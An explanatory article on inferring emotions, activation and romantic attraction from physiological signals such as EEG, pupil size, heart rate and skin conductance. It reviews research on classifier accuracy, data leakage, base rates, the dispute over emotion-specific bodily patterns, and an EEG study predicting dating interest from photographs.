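# Inferring emotions and attraction from physiological signals: reliability, privacy and misuse

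## What body signals measure, and how a feeling is inferred from them

Emotion inference from physiological signals means recording a person's bodily activity and using a computer program to estimate what the person feels. A physiological signal is any measurement of that activity, such as scalp voltage, gaze direction, pupil width, heart rate or how easily the skin conducts electricity. The program is usually a classifier, which is trained on recordings that someone has already labeled and then sorts new ones into a few categories, such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Researchers have proposed such systems for games, teaching software, driver monitoring and health care. Some have used the same method to try to infer whom a person finds attractive, the person's sexual orientation, or whether the person has a paraphilic interest, meaning a persistent sexual interest in unusual objects, acts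 or partners.

The argument for using sensors is that, unlike questionnaires, they record continuously without interrupting people or relying on their answers. But all of these signals also change for reasons unrelated to feeling.

### The signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes at the scalp through electrodes in a cap or headset. The voltages come mostly from large groups of neurons firing at the same time in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 neurons, according to *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models* (Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos, 2025), and the skull and scalp blur the signal to a resolution of two or three centimetres. The amygdala, which is very important for fear, lies five or six centimetres down. Its signal weakens at least a hundredfold before it reaches the scalp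 and largely disappears into the noise. EEG can, however, time brain activity to within thousandths of a second. Researchers can show a picture many times and average the responses, which cancels most of the unrelated activity. The result is called an event-related potential (ERP).

Muscle activity often contaminates EEG recordings. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives typical amplitudes of 5 to 20 microvolts for brain signals and 50 to 100 microvolts for blink or muscle artefacts. Frowning and jaw clenching add power above about 20 cycles per second, a range that emotion classifiers commonly use. A classifier that seems to detect displeasure from brain activity may therefore be relying partly on muscle signals from a frown.

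A gaze tracker shines infrared light on the eye and films the pupil and the light's reflection. Software uses these images to work out where the person is looking. The record consists of fixations, when the gaze rests on a point, and saccades, the quick jumps between points. Gaze depends heavily on what someone is trying to do and whether they can do it. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which a few seconds of gaze data were enough to tell whether a user knew the language on the screen.

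The pupil widens with arousal and mental effort, but light changes its size much more, typically from about 2 to 8 millimetres across the range of light levels. In *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance*, Pan, Klímová and colleagues (2022) had people solve easy or hard arithmetic problems they heard while looking at a screen that stepped through ten levels of brightness. Harder problems widened the pupil by about 0.2 millimetres at the dim end, and little or not at all at the bright end. The experiment varied effort, so it remains open whether emotional arousal follows the same curve. *Cognitive and Ocular Factors Jointly Determine Pupil Responses under Equiluminance* describes the general difficulty of interpreting pupil size as an "inverse problem", because the single measurement at each moment has more than one possible cause.

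Electrodes on the chest measure heart rate by detecting the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG), while optical sensors on the finger, wrist or ear detect the change in blood volume at each beat. Software can also compute heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall when the body's stress response is active. Movement is a confounder, since climbing stairs raises heart rate whatever the person's mood. The effect of mental effort can also be small. Pan's participants rated the hard sums 3.8 out of 5 for difficulty and the easy ones 1.3, yet their heart rates averaged 68.1 beats per minute on the hard sums and 66.6 on the easy ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

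Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity, depends on sweat. The branch of the nervous system that readies the body for action also drives the sweat glands of the palms and soles. A device passes a very small current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers, and the conductance rises as the sweat ducts fill. Heat also raises it, sometimes before the person notices feeling hot, according to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*. Humidity and loud noise affect the reading too, and *Disturbances in Electrodermal Activity Recordings Due to Different Noises in the Environment* concludes that the measure is very sensitive but not specific. Even in a quiet room at a steady temperature, skin conductance poorly distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant excitement. *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* therefore recommends pairing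 it with another signal or with the person's own report.

### What a camera can capture

Measuring EEG or skin conductance requires electrodes against the body, but gaze, pupil size and heart rate can be measured without contact. Eye trackers can sit below a screen, and *PupilSense* (Shah, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) presents an application that estimates pupil diameter from ordinary webcam video. A camera can also detect the pulse, because each beat slightly changes the colour of the skin. This method, called remote photoplethysmography, needs only a simple camera and some visible skin, according to *SkinMap* (Maleki, Akbari and colleagues, 2025).

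The largest test of the pulse method so far is Google's *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed consenting participants' faces for eight seconds after they unlocked their phones, and compared the estimated heart rate with an ECG. Among 101 people going about their normal lives, the average error per person was about 6%. But the system got a usable reading from only 43% of the videos, and that share fell from 58% in the group with the lightest skin to 25% in the group with the darkest. In a separate laboratory test, one participant who sat far from the camera produced no valid reading. Head motion, heavy video compression and uncontrolled lighting also lower accuracy (*Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System*, 2025). So a phone at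 arm's length can measure heart rate without the user doing anything, but that result does not apply to a crowd filmed from across a street.

Bilalpur, Kia and colleagues (2020), in *Gender and Emotion Recognition from Implicit User Behavior Signals*, argued that EEG and eye movements protect privacy because nobody can record them without the user's express cooperation. That is still broadly true of EEG, but the methods described above make it much harder to maintain for eye movements.

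### From a recording to an output

DEAP, a public data set that emotion researchers use widely, gives a concrete picture of how the inference works. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, describe the data and ran a full analysis on them. In outline:

1. Stimulus: each of 32 volunteers watches 40 one-minute music videos, which the designers chose to provoke emotional responses.
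2. Recording: 32 scalp electrodes sample the voltage 512 times a second, while other sensors record skin conductance, breathing, and eye and muscle activity.
3. Cleaning: software filters out very slow and very fast changes and removes traces of eye movement. A common tool is independent component analysis, which splits the mixed recording into separate sources so that an analyst can delete the ones that look like blinks or muscle.
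4. Features: software reduces each recording to a list of numbers, such as the power of the signal in several frequency bands at each electrode. Some newer systems skip this step and train on nearly raw signals.
5. Label: after each video the volunteer rates the experience from 1 to 9 on several scales, including pleasantness and arousal. Khan and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as "high" and the rest as "low".
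6. Training: the classifier receives the features and labels of most of the recordings. Khan and colleagues used a very simple kind, which just stores them.
7. Test: the classifier receives the features of recordings that the researchers kept back, without the labels.
8. Output: for each of these, the classifier finds the five most similar stored recordings and returns the label that most of them carry. The researchers then count how often it matches the volunteer's rating.

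The output is a guess about a label. In DEAP, the label comes from a rating that a person gave after watching a video, with the rating scale split into two classes at an arbitrary point. Ratings of 5 and 6 fall in different classes, while ratings of 6 and 9 fall in the same one.

Other data sets label feelings less directly. In SEED, another popular collection, 15 volunteers watched 15 film clips that the designers had labeled in advance as positive, neutral or negative. A volunteer who was bored by a "positive" clip still counts as positive. A classifier can therefore get the label right just by detecting which clip was playing. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, examined three published systems on SEED and a similar data set. They could identify the clip from the systems' internal representations at six to fifteen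 times the rate of chance, and every system they tested lost accuracy when the test clips were new to its classifier. A "positive" output from such a system means, at least in part, that the recording resembles others made during the same clip.

Bilalpur and colleagues used a third kind of label. Their volunteers looked at photographs of faces, and the classifier had to identify whether each face showed a positive or a negative emotion. The work is called emotion recognition, but a correct answer identified the emotion shown in the photograph, even if the viewer felt nothing.

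### Affect, emotion, attraction, sexual arousal and orientation

A label can also stand for quite different states, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant, and how aroused or calm, a person feels. An emotion is more specific, such as fear, anger or joy. Psychologists disagree about whether emotions are distinct natural kinds or regions on those two scales. Two people can have similar affect but different emotions. For example, a man backing away from a dog and a man shouting at another driver may both be in a highly aroused, unpleasant state, but one is afraid and the other is angry.

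Romantic attraction is wanting to date or be close to a particular person, and studies usually measure it by asking participants. Someone can enjoy a first date and laugh throughout without being attracted to the other person or wanting a second date.

Sexual arousal is a momentary bodily and mental response to a sexual stimulus. It can occur without any desire for the person shown, as when a viewer responds to an erotic film but has no interest in meeting the actors. Someone can also long for a colleague without being sexually aroused. The term is easy to misread because in research on affect, "arousal" by itself means activation, so an exam or a near miss on the road causes high arousal.

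Sexual orientation is a lasting pattern of attraction to one or more genders, together with how a person identifies. A gay man is still gay if he shows no response to an erotic film of two men while he is exhausted or frightened.

Each of these distinctions involves something the sensors do not record. Idesis and colleagues list emotional, cognitive and sexual arousal as causes of a change in pupil size, so a wide pupil alone does not show which one caused it. Attraction is directed at someone, and a heartbeat does not show who that is. Gaze does show whom a person was looking at, but people look at each other for many reasons. Orientation extends over years and includes the person's own understanding of it, and a single recording session captures neither.

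### New recordings or new people

A test is informative only if the classifier has had no access to the answers. Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the classifier during training, which makes the measured accuracy too high.

Khan and colleagues showed how easily this happens. Researchers often cut a one-minute recording into short pieces to get more examples, and then divide the pieces at random between training and test. Neighbouring seconds of one recording are very alike, for reasons as dull as a slow drift in the electrodes, and they all carry the same label. So the classifier only has to match each test piece to its neighbours. On DEAP, accuracy at telling high from low pleasantness rose from about 53% with whole recordings to over 90% with six pieces per video and nearly 100% with sixty. When all the pieces of a video stayed on the same side of the split,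 accuracy stayed at about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Then they put an EEG cap on a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour, cut the record into 40 imaginary trials and gave these random labels. Accuracy climbed in the same way. (The 52% belongs to one very simple classifier and sets no limit on what better ones can do.)

Accuracy also depends on whose recordings are in the test. Some studies train and test a model on different recordings from the same people. This is a fair test for a headset that its owner will calibrate at home, provided the test data come from a separate session or block. Other studies test the model on people left out of the training, which is the relevant test for any system meant for strangers. Accuracy is usually lower in these studies because skulls, baseline rhythms and the brain activity that accompanies happiness differ from person to person.

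EEG also differs enough between people to identify them. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that identified the right person out of 40 in 62.6% of cases, against 2.5% by chance. This matters most when each person's label is fixed, as with the diagnosis of a disease. If recordings of one patient appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can recognize the patient and return the diagnosis it learned for them. The paper reports that the accuracy of such systems has dropped from above 95% to around 60% on people who were not in the training data. Emotion labels largely avoid this problem, since the same person may be happy in one recording and sad in the next. But sexual orientation is a fixed label, like a diagnosis, so an accuracy figure for it means very little unless the people in the test data were absent from the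 training data.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It hides the difference between two kinds of error, so a fuller account uses four other quantities. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the state is among the people or moments tested. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and it depends on the other three:

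PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Take an invented example. A wristband flags anger with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and its wearer is angry in 5% of moments. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry, and the wristband flags 45 of them. Of the 950 other moments it wrongly flags 95. That makes 140 flags, of which 45 are right:

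PPV = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

Two in three of the device's flags are false, even though it is 90% accurate. A wristband that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate but useless. Razmara and colleagues therefore consider accuracy alone insufficient, particularly when one class is much rarer than the other. One alternative they list is balanced accuracy, which for a yes-or-no test is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The wristband that never flags anything would score 50% on this measure.

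Balanced accuracy still leaves out the base rate, which can differ greatly between a laboratory and everyday life. In an experiment where half the recordings show anger, the same wristband has a PPV of 90%. If the wearer is angry 1% of the time, the PPV is about 8%. At the original base rate of 5%, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

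## How reliably emotions can be inferred

Classifiers that identify emotions from bodily signals are built on the assumption that each emotion has its own bodily pattern. Psychologists have disputed this for more than a century. If anger does have its own pattern, a classifier that learned it in a laboratory should also recognise anger in a traffic jam. Otherwise, the classifier can only learn how people's bodies responded in the situations its designers chose, and it may fail in others.

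### The dispute over bodily patterns

On the classical view, each emotion has a characteristic pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, breathing, blood vessels and sweat glands. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, but on this view the body is in the same underlying state each time. The pattern is usually compared to a fingerprint, because an examiner can match two prints of one finger even though they differ with pressure and sweat. Defenders attribute larger differences to people's efforts to control their feelings, social rules about showing them, or measurement error. The psychologist Robert Levenson holds a weaker version, in which laboratory films and photographs are often too mild to evoke the pattern, so it should appear more clearly in real life. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*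 describes a looser "prototype" view, which allows episodes of an emotion to vary but still expects a typical pattern, common enough to identify the emotion.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reject all of these. In their theory of constructed emotion, "anger" is a name that people give to a varied population of episodes that share a meaning or purpose. The body's activity depends on what the person is doing or about to do. An angry person about to throw a punch needs a faster heartbeat than an angry person sulking in a chair. The theory therefore predicts large differences within one emotion and considerable overlap between emotions, so one episode of anger may resemble an episode of fear more than it resembles another episode of anger.

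The largest test of these predictions is *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 adult participants. Barrett is one of its senior authors, so the work comes from one side of the dispute. The pooled studies tried to induce anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state, usually with films, music, imagery or a staged provocation, while recording measures such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance.

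Siegel and colleagues had enough data to judge 35 pairings of a state with a bodily measure, and in 22 of them the measure changed reliably from its resting level. But it was hard to tell from the changes which emotion had caused them. For example, the brief jumps in skin conductance that follow a burst of sweat rose by 0.45 standard deviations in both anger and sadness, 0.48 in disgust, 0.50 in happiness and 0.61 in fear, compared with 0.15 in the neutral state. Happiness and sadness also raised the breathing rate by nearly the same amount (0.47 and 0.41). Anger and fear raised it more, but by amounts that varied widely between studies.

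Siegel and colleagues checked whether that inconsistency depended on how researchers had induced the emotion, who the participants were and how careful the recording had been. No group of these features explained more than 5% of the variation for any emotion they could analyse. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results made the average changes even smaller.

They also looked for patterns across several measures at once. They used a classifier to sort 241 cases, each consisting of one study's average changes for one state, into the six states. It was right in 76 cases, or 31.5%. This was barely better than always answering "anger", which would have scored 31.1% because 75 of the cases were anger, though it was above the one in six expected from blind guessing. The classifier correctly identified only 4 of the 37 fear cases and 5 of the 39 happiness cases.

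This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most studies had recorded only a few of the measures, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values. The cases were also group averages, and a classifier could work well for individual people even if group averages from different laboratories look alike. The meta-analysis still counts against a pattern that holds across laboratories, methods and participants, which is close to what a commercial device would need. It does not settle the theoretical dispute in Barrett's favour, because few of the original studies varied the situation or the action the person was preparing for, which her theory says should matter. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

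### Finding patterns by combining signals

Others reply that studying each measure separately can miss differences between emotions. Two emotions might raise heart rate and sweating by the same average amounts, but the increases might happen together in one emotion and one after the other in the second. Averages would hide this difference, while a method that follows all the signals jointly could find it. *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* makes this case for analysing pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance together, and adds that such methods don't require researchers to decide in advance how many emotions there are.

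In *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions*, Kragel and Labar (2013) distinguished induced emotions using skin, heart, breathing and stomach activity along with self-reports. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) reported that changing states of the autonomic nervous system arise during emotions and also appear in the body's activity at rest.

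Siegel and colleagues had already given two answers to the earlier work, one of them statistical. A classifier only has to find that a recording is closer to one category's average than to another's, and that average need not describe any real episode. The average middle-class American family in 2014 had 3.13 members, though no actual family did. This matters for a theory of what emotions are, but much less to someone building a device, who would be content with a statistical summary that gave right answers.

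Kragel and LaBar's pattern for an emotion did not match the pattern that an earlier team had found with the same films and music. If the pattern for sadness changes between two laboratories that show people the same material, a classifier trained in one is of little use in the other. Experiments with only one film or task for each emotion raise a related doubt, because a bodily state that marks the disgust film might belong to disgust or merely to that film. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes the problem more generally. Researchers pick clips or scenarios that separate the emotions as cleanly as possible, train a classifier to separate them, and then take its success as evidence that each emotion has a biological signature.

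The most helpful experiment would be to induce the same emotion in several ways, train a classifier on data from some of them, and test it on data from the others with new people. EEG researchers have now run a version of this experiment.

### When the classifier learns the film clip

Published scores suggest that EEG can succeed where heart and skin signals do not, perhaps because it records the cortex directly. Xu and Plataniotis cite two systems from 2025 that report accuracies of 97.7% and 92.4% on SEED, a dataset in which 15 volunteers watched clips labelled positive, neutral or negative. Guessing would give about 33%. Both figures are for people who were absent from the training data, a condition that many weaker studies do not meet.

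But a system can still get the label by recognising the clip. Testing it on people who were left out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because they watch the same clips with the same labels. Li and colleagues had reasoned that emotion data are free of the "identity shortcut" found in medical EEG. Xu and Plataniotis argue that a system can infer the label from the clip even when it can't infer it from the person's identity.

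The study covers three published systems, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. All three learn by comparing recordings from different people who watched the same clip and treating those recordings as alike. This may be why the clip is so easy to recover, though the study did not test this. Besides SEED, the study used FACED, a collection of recordings from 123 people who watched 28 clips meant to produce nine emotional states.

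A system might identify a clip partly by recognizing its emotion, which narrows down the candidates. To rule this out, Xu and Plataniotis sorted the clips into arbitrary groups, each with one clip from every emotion, so that knowing the emotion didn't help identify the group. They trained classifiers to predict the group and tested them on new people. Accuracy was between 6 and 47 percentage points higher on clips from the training data than on new ones. The classifiers had learned features of brain activity that were specific to particular clips and shared across viewers.

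In each round of the decisive test, the researchers removed a group of people and a group of clips from the training data, retrained the final classifier on the rest, and tested it on the removed people watching the removed clips. For comparison, they tested the same people on clips that had stayed in the training data. Both conditions used the same amount of training data, so any difference in score comes from whether the classifier had been trained on the clips.

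The table below shows results for the simplest task, telling positive from negative clips in the FACED dataset. Scores are balanced accuracy in percent, with chance at 50. The shuffled-label columns come from a control run.

| System | Familiar clips | New clips | Familiar clips, shuffled labels | New clips, shuffled labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7 | 60.2 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 17.9 |
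| MSHCL | 76.4 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 5.4 |
| DAEST | 81.8 | 61.0 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 26.1 |

DAEST has the best score on familiar clips, 81.8%, but falls 20.8 points to 61.0% on new clips. That is 11 points above chance, which at first sight suggests some real ability to infer emotions.

In a control run, Xu and Plataniotis shuffled the training labels across people and clips, so that the labels carried no information, and repeated the whole procedure. An unbiased procedure should then score about 50%, but DAEST scored 54.7% on familiar clips and 60.1% on new ones. Its scores were above 50% because the published code saves many versions of the classifier during training and keeps whichever scores best on the test data. Some versions do well by luck, and high scores by luck are more likely when the test set is small, as it is for the new clips.

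So the procedure alone makes new clips look 5.4 points better than familiar ones, and this hides part of the loss. The correction subtracts the difference that appears with shuffled labels from the difference that appears with real ones:

corrected loss = (81.76 − 61.01) − (54.73 − 60.10) = 20.75 + 5.37 = 26.12 points

On new clips, DAEST scored 61.0% with real labels and 60.1% with meaningless, shuffled ones. CLISA scored slightly lower with real labels than with shuffled ones.

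The corrected loss ranged from 2 to 44 points across all the combinations that Xu and Plataniotis could test. The largest loss was for DAEST on the nine-way version of FACED. On SEED, CLISA and DAEST each lost about 12 points.

The exact sizes are uncertain. The correction assumes that lucky selection adds as much to a working classifier as to a useless one, but a classifier that is already right four times in five has less to gain from luck, so the corrected figures may be somewhat too high. However, the clips were held out only from the final classifier. The part of each system that turns EEG into features had already trained on all of them, which would make the measured loss too small. The study also did not test the two systems with the highest scores on SEED.

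MSHCL is the exception that supports the case for EEG. It lost only 2.4 points before correction, and its 74.0% on new clips is almost 16 points above its score with shuffled labels. Some EEG patterns linked to positive and negative feelings, or at least to positive and negative films, seem to carry over to new people and new material. However, Xu and Plataniotis could not reproduce the system's published accuracy of 89.3% on SEED. Their run reached 48.2%, and they excluded that combination of system and dataset.

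Xu and Plataniotis interpret the losses as memorisation. Barrett's theory suggests an additional explanation: two clips meant to cause joy may cause quite different episodes of joy, so that what a system learns from one does not help it recognise the other. The arbitrary-group test shows that memorisation explains a large part of the losses, but it cannot rule out the second explanation. Both have the same practical consequence, because a system used outside the laboratory would always face stimuli it had not been trained on.

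### Other ways a score gets inflated

DEAP is less affected by this problem because its labels are the volunteers' own ratings, which can differ for the same video. But Xu and Plataniotis cite work by Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues in which accuracy on DEAP ranged from roughly 50% to 90% depending only on how the researchers divided the data. Khan and colleagues got almost the same range by splitting pieces of each recording between the training and test sets.

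EEG studies commonly test models on people whose data was also used to train them. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 63 deep-learning studies, mostly aimed at medical uses, of which only 27% clearly kept each person's data out of one set or the other. Del Pup and colleagues then trained over 100,000 models on tasks such as detecting Parkinson's disease. They recommend three separate groups of people: one for training, one for deciding when to stop training, and one for the final score. Many studies use the same group for the last two purposes.

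Merging those two groups produced the 60% score with shuffled labels, and Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much it can add to a score. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Suo and colleagues saved 80 copies in each training run on SEED and picked the best one using one set of trials. Then they scored that copy both on those trials and on others from the same session. For one widely used type of network, choosing among 80 copies instead of 5 raised the score on the trials used for choosing by 6.2 points. On the other trials the score changed by −1.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so the apparent improvement came entirely from picking a copy that happened to suit the trials used for choosing.

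The penalty does not always occur. When training and testing used separate sessions with the same person, the same comparison on SEED raised the score by 8.1 points, and 4.5 of those points also appeared on the other trials, so some copies really were better. But identifying them required the correct answers from the test session, which a headset in use would not have. When Suo and colleagues chose the copy using a separate validation session, searching more copies made no clear difference.

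Resting heart rate and sweating differ between people, so software for wearable sensors usually expresses each reading relative to the wearer's baseline. *Baseline normalization choices inflate classification performance in wearable health monitoring*, an August 2026 study of 52 people, reports that the choice of method alone can raise the measured accuracy.

Published figures are hard to compare because systems are scored in so many ways. A paper that reports 90% may describe a worse system than one that reports 65%. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili et al., 2025) examined 216 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found no common procedure. The papers differed in their data sets, how they cleaned the signal and divided the data, which measure of success they reported, and even the point at which a rating counted as "high".

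### What each kind of label leaves out

Better testing would not settle which emotion label is correct. Emotion data sets take their labels from three sources, all incomplete.

A label based on a film clip describes what the clip was meant to make people feel, which may differ from what a viewer felt. The same problem arises when researchers assign people a situation instead of a film. In *Automated classification of conversation valence and arousal using autonomic nervous system responses*, Chatterjee, Miller and colleagues (2026) recorded heart rate, sweating, breathing and skin temperature in 51 pairs of people as they talked. The classifier had to distinguish four kinds of conversation, designed to be pleasant or unpleasant and lively or calm. This is much closer to ordinary life than watching clips alone, but people may still enjoy parts of a conversation designed to be unpleasant.

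A self-report comes from the person who had the feeling, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show when the feeling occurred. Kukhilava and colleagues note that emotional responses usually last a few seconds while recordings run for one to four minutes, so most of a recording labelled "high arousal" may show someone in a fairly neutral state. People also use rating scales differently, and one volunteer's 7 may be another's 5. Self-reports also include only what people noticed and were willing to say, which is a problem for a technology promoted as not needing to rely on people's answers. Attraction classifiers have the same problem because they also learn mostly from self-reports.

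The third kind of label comes from observers who watch a recording of the person and judge the emotion. AMIGOS, another public EEG collection, has labels of this kind. Observers can mark when an expression changes, but they miss feelings the person did not show. One reason Kukhilava and colleagues give for using EEG is that faces and voices follow cultural norms and are partly under conscious control. But observers base their judgments on those same faces and voices, so an EEG system trained to reproduce their labels still has this problem.

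*Author Reply* (2018), written by researchers at Caltech and the Sorbonne, argues that there is no consensus yet on what emotions are. It proposes that researchers treat emotions as hidden variables and infer them from several measures together, rather than treating any one measure as the truth. On this approach, an accuracy of 95% against self-reports would show that a method agrees well with self-reports, but not how well it tracks the emotion itself.

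### Wearables, new people and daily life

WESAD, the main public data set for wristbands and chest straps, is still small, although these devices are easier to wear than an EEG cap and could be used to collect far more data. It contains laboratory recordings of 15 people during a stressful task, an amusing task, meditation and rest. According to *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* (October 2026), the original benchmarks on WESAD reached at most 80% accuracy in distinguishing three states.

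Higher reported accuracies have tended to drop when models are tested on new people. The same paper describes a model with a reported accuracy above 98% on three states, which fell sharply when other researchers tested it on people it had not trained on. It also cites a systematic review that found performance on new people to be far lower than studies typically report.

One reason is that people's bodies differ in how they express the same rating. *A subject-specific mechanistic model of affect*, from September 2026, related people's ratings of pleasantness and arousal to 14 measures of brain activity, blood gases and blood pressure. In two example participants, an equation fitted to that person alone accounted for over 90% of the variation in the ratings. A single equation for everyone accounted for about 10%. The first figure flatters the method, since an equation with 14 inputs can fit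 a limited number of ratings closely without predicting new ones. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a device calibrated to its owner has a much better chance than one meant for strangers. (That would make it more accurate, which is a separate matter from making it harmless.)

Daily life adds difficulties that no split of laboratory data can reproduce. Even with the standard video clips used in the study of 52 people, classifiers did worse after longer exposure, perhaps because the participants' bodies had got used to the material. The researchers expect the problem to change substantially outside the laboratory, where people move about, their resting state drifts, and anxiety often comes from something new and unpredictable or has no obvious cause. Without a clip chosen to evoke a known emotion, the only label available is what the wearer reports when prompted by a phone.

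Researchers have started to record in these conditions. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes a 2025 study that estimated pleasantness and arousal from five days of continuous heart rate, skin conductance and movement at the wrist. The paper also cites a 2023 review that called the move from the laboratory to everyday life the field's central open problem. The accuracy figures above for new people all come from laboratory recordings, so they may not hold for a wristband worn to work.

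Even less is known about which people such devices work poorly for. The SEED dataset has 15 volunteers from a laboratory in Shanghai, and WESAD also has 15. Samples this small cannot show whether accuracy differs by culture, disability, medication or neurodivergence, and a single average over everyone tested would hide any differences. *Continuous Emotion Recognition Using EDA-Graphs* lists limited diversity as a weakness of CASE, one of the larger public collections of physiological recordings. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues covered only non-clinical samples.

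The choice of participants may affect results considerably. In studies of fear, volunteers from the general community showed a clear rise in heart rate, while students showed almost none. Studies of anger with only women found larger rises in blood pressure than studies with only men. These comparisons are between separate studies, so other differences in the experiments may explain the results. Even so, a classifier trained on the students would have learned almost no link between fear and a rise in heart rate.

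For some groups, the likely errors can be predicted from how the sensors and labels work. Beta-blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse and damp its response to stress, so a system that relies on heart rate would tend to classify people who take them as calm. A tremor adds muscle activity to EEG recordings and movement to wrist-sensor data. Some autistic people find it hard to identify their own feelings, which makes their self-reports less reliable as labels. Only tests with the people concerned can show how large these errors are in practice.

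### Narrower inferences

The data that undermine emotion detection give more support to measuring activation, meaning how stirred up the body is, whatever the reason. In the meta-analysis, skin conductance responses could not separate fear from happiness, but they rose in all five emotions and hardly at all in the neutral state, as one would expect from a measure of activation. *Detection and Classification of Physiological Activation States Through Biosignal Analysis* (October 2026) is designed around this limit. Using the WESAD recordings, it puts stress and amusement together in one class and rest and meditation in the other. Such a system can detect that something has excited the wearer, but it isn't designed to detect whether the wearer is enjoying it.

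Activation is easier to detect than an emotion, but still not easy. In the skin conductance results, readings typically rise by half a standard deviation when people are excited. If excited and resting readings both follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by about 80%, so a single reading is weak evidence. A device would have to combine many readings or several signals, and also rule out heat and exercise.

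Some systems sold or studied as emotion detectors may be detecting activation instead. In *Fear Detection Using Electroencephalogram and Artificial Intelligence*, Serna, Salazar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 studies that detected fear from EEG, with accuracies up to about 93%, and noted that several lacked independent validation. The highest accuracy came from a flight simulator, where a person in difficulty is probably frightened but is certainly also busy, alert and under stress.

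*Fear-EEG-AI* (2026), a later paper by the same team (Serna, Salazar and colleagues), states that EEG does not measure fear directly and cannot by itself separate fear from anxiety, acute stress, vigilance, heavy mental load or a startle. It proposes that systems report a "fear-compatible" state and that developers list the other states they have not excluded. Under that rule, the simulator result would stand, but as detection of a fear-compatible state. Such detection might still be useful for checking on an older person who lives alone, one of the uses the team has in mind, because a relative who receives an alert can telephone and ask. It would be a poor basis for deciding that a stranger was afraid and therefore had something to hide.

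Drowsiness, at the low end of the activation scale, is a better target than most emotions because researchers can label it without asking people how they feel. Someone who is falling asleep misses signals, reacts late and closes their eyes for longer, all of which researchers can record. The brain's rhythms also change markedly on the way into sleep, which is why sleep clinics use EEG to tell its stages apart. Researchers still have to show that a drowsiness detector works on new drivers, on real roads, and when few drivers are actually nodding off, but they can check its errors against these measurements.

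## Romantic attraction and its use in dating

Romantic attraction has no outward sign comparable to the missed signals and closing eyes that researchers can use to check a drowsiness detector. Researchers usually ask participants whether they would like to date someone they have just met or seen in a photograph, then test whether a classifier can predict the answer from bodily signals. Several hope that dating services will use such predictions to match people better.

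### Predicting interest in a photograph

Yuan, He and Liu (2022) simulated a dating app similar to Tinder in *Is Mate Preference Recognizable Based on Electroencephalogram Signals?* Fifty single, heterosexual students each looked at 360 photographs of the opposite sex over two sessions, while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG. After seeing each photograph for three seconds, the student rated their wish to date the person on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

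People rarely want to date a stranger they see in a photograph, so the researchers selected more attractive faces and fewer unattractive ones than a random sample would contain. They based the selection on 60 other students' ratings of 1,600 faces. Attraction was still rare. Students answered "somewhat" or "very much" in 1,439 usable trials and "not at all" in 15,298. The researchers excluded trials with the answer "a little" to make the two classes more distinct.

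They then picked 1,439 of the "not at all" trials at random to make the classes equal in size, and reduced each recording to 915 numbers describing the signal's power in five frequency bands at each electrode and the differences in power between the left and right sides of the head. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. In each of ten rounds, they trained it on recordings from some of the students and tested it on recordings from the others. Its accuracy averaged 85.3%, with a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 84.9%.

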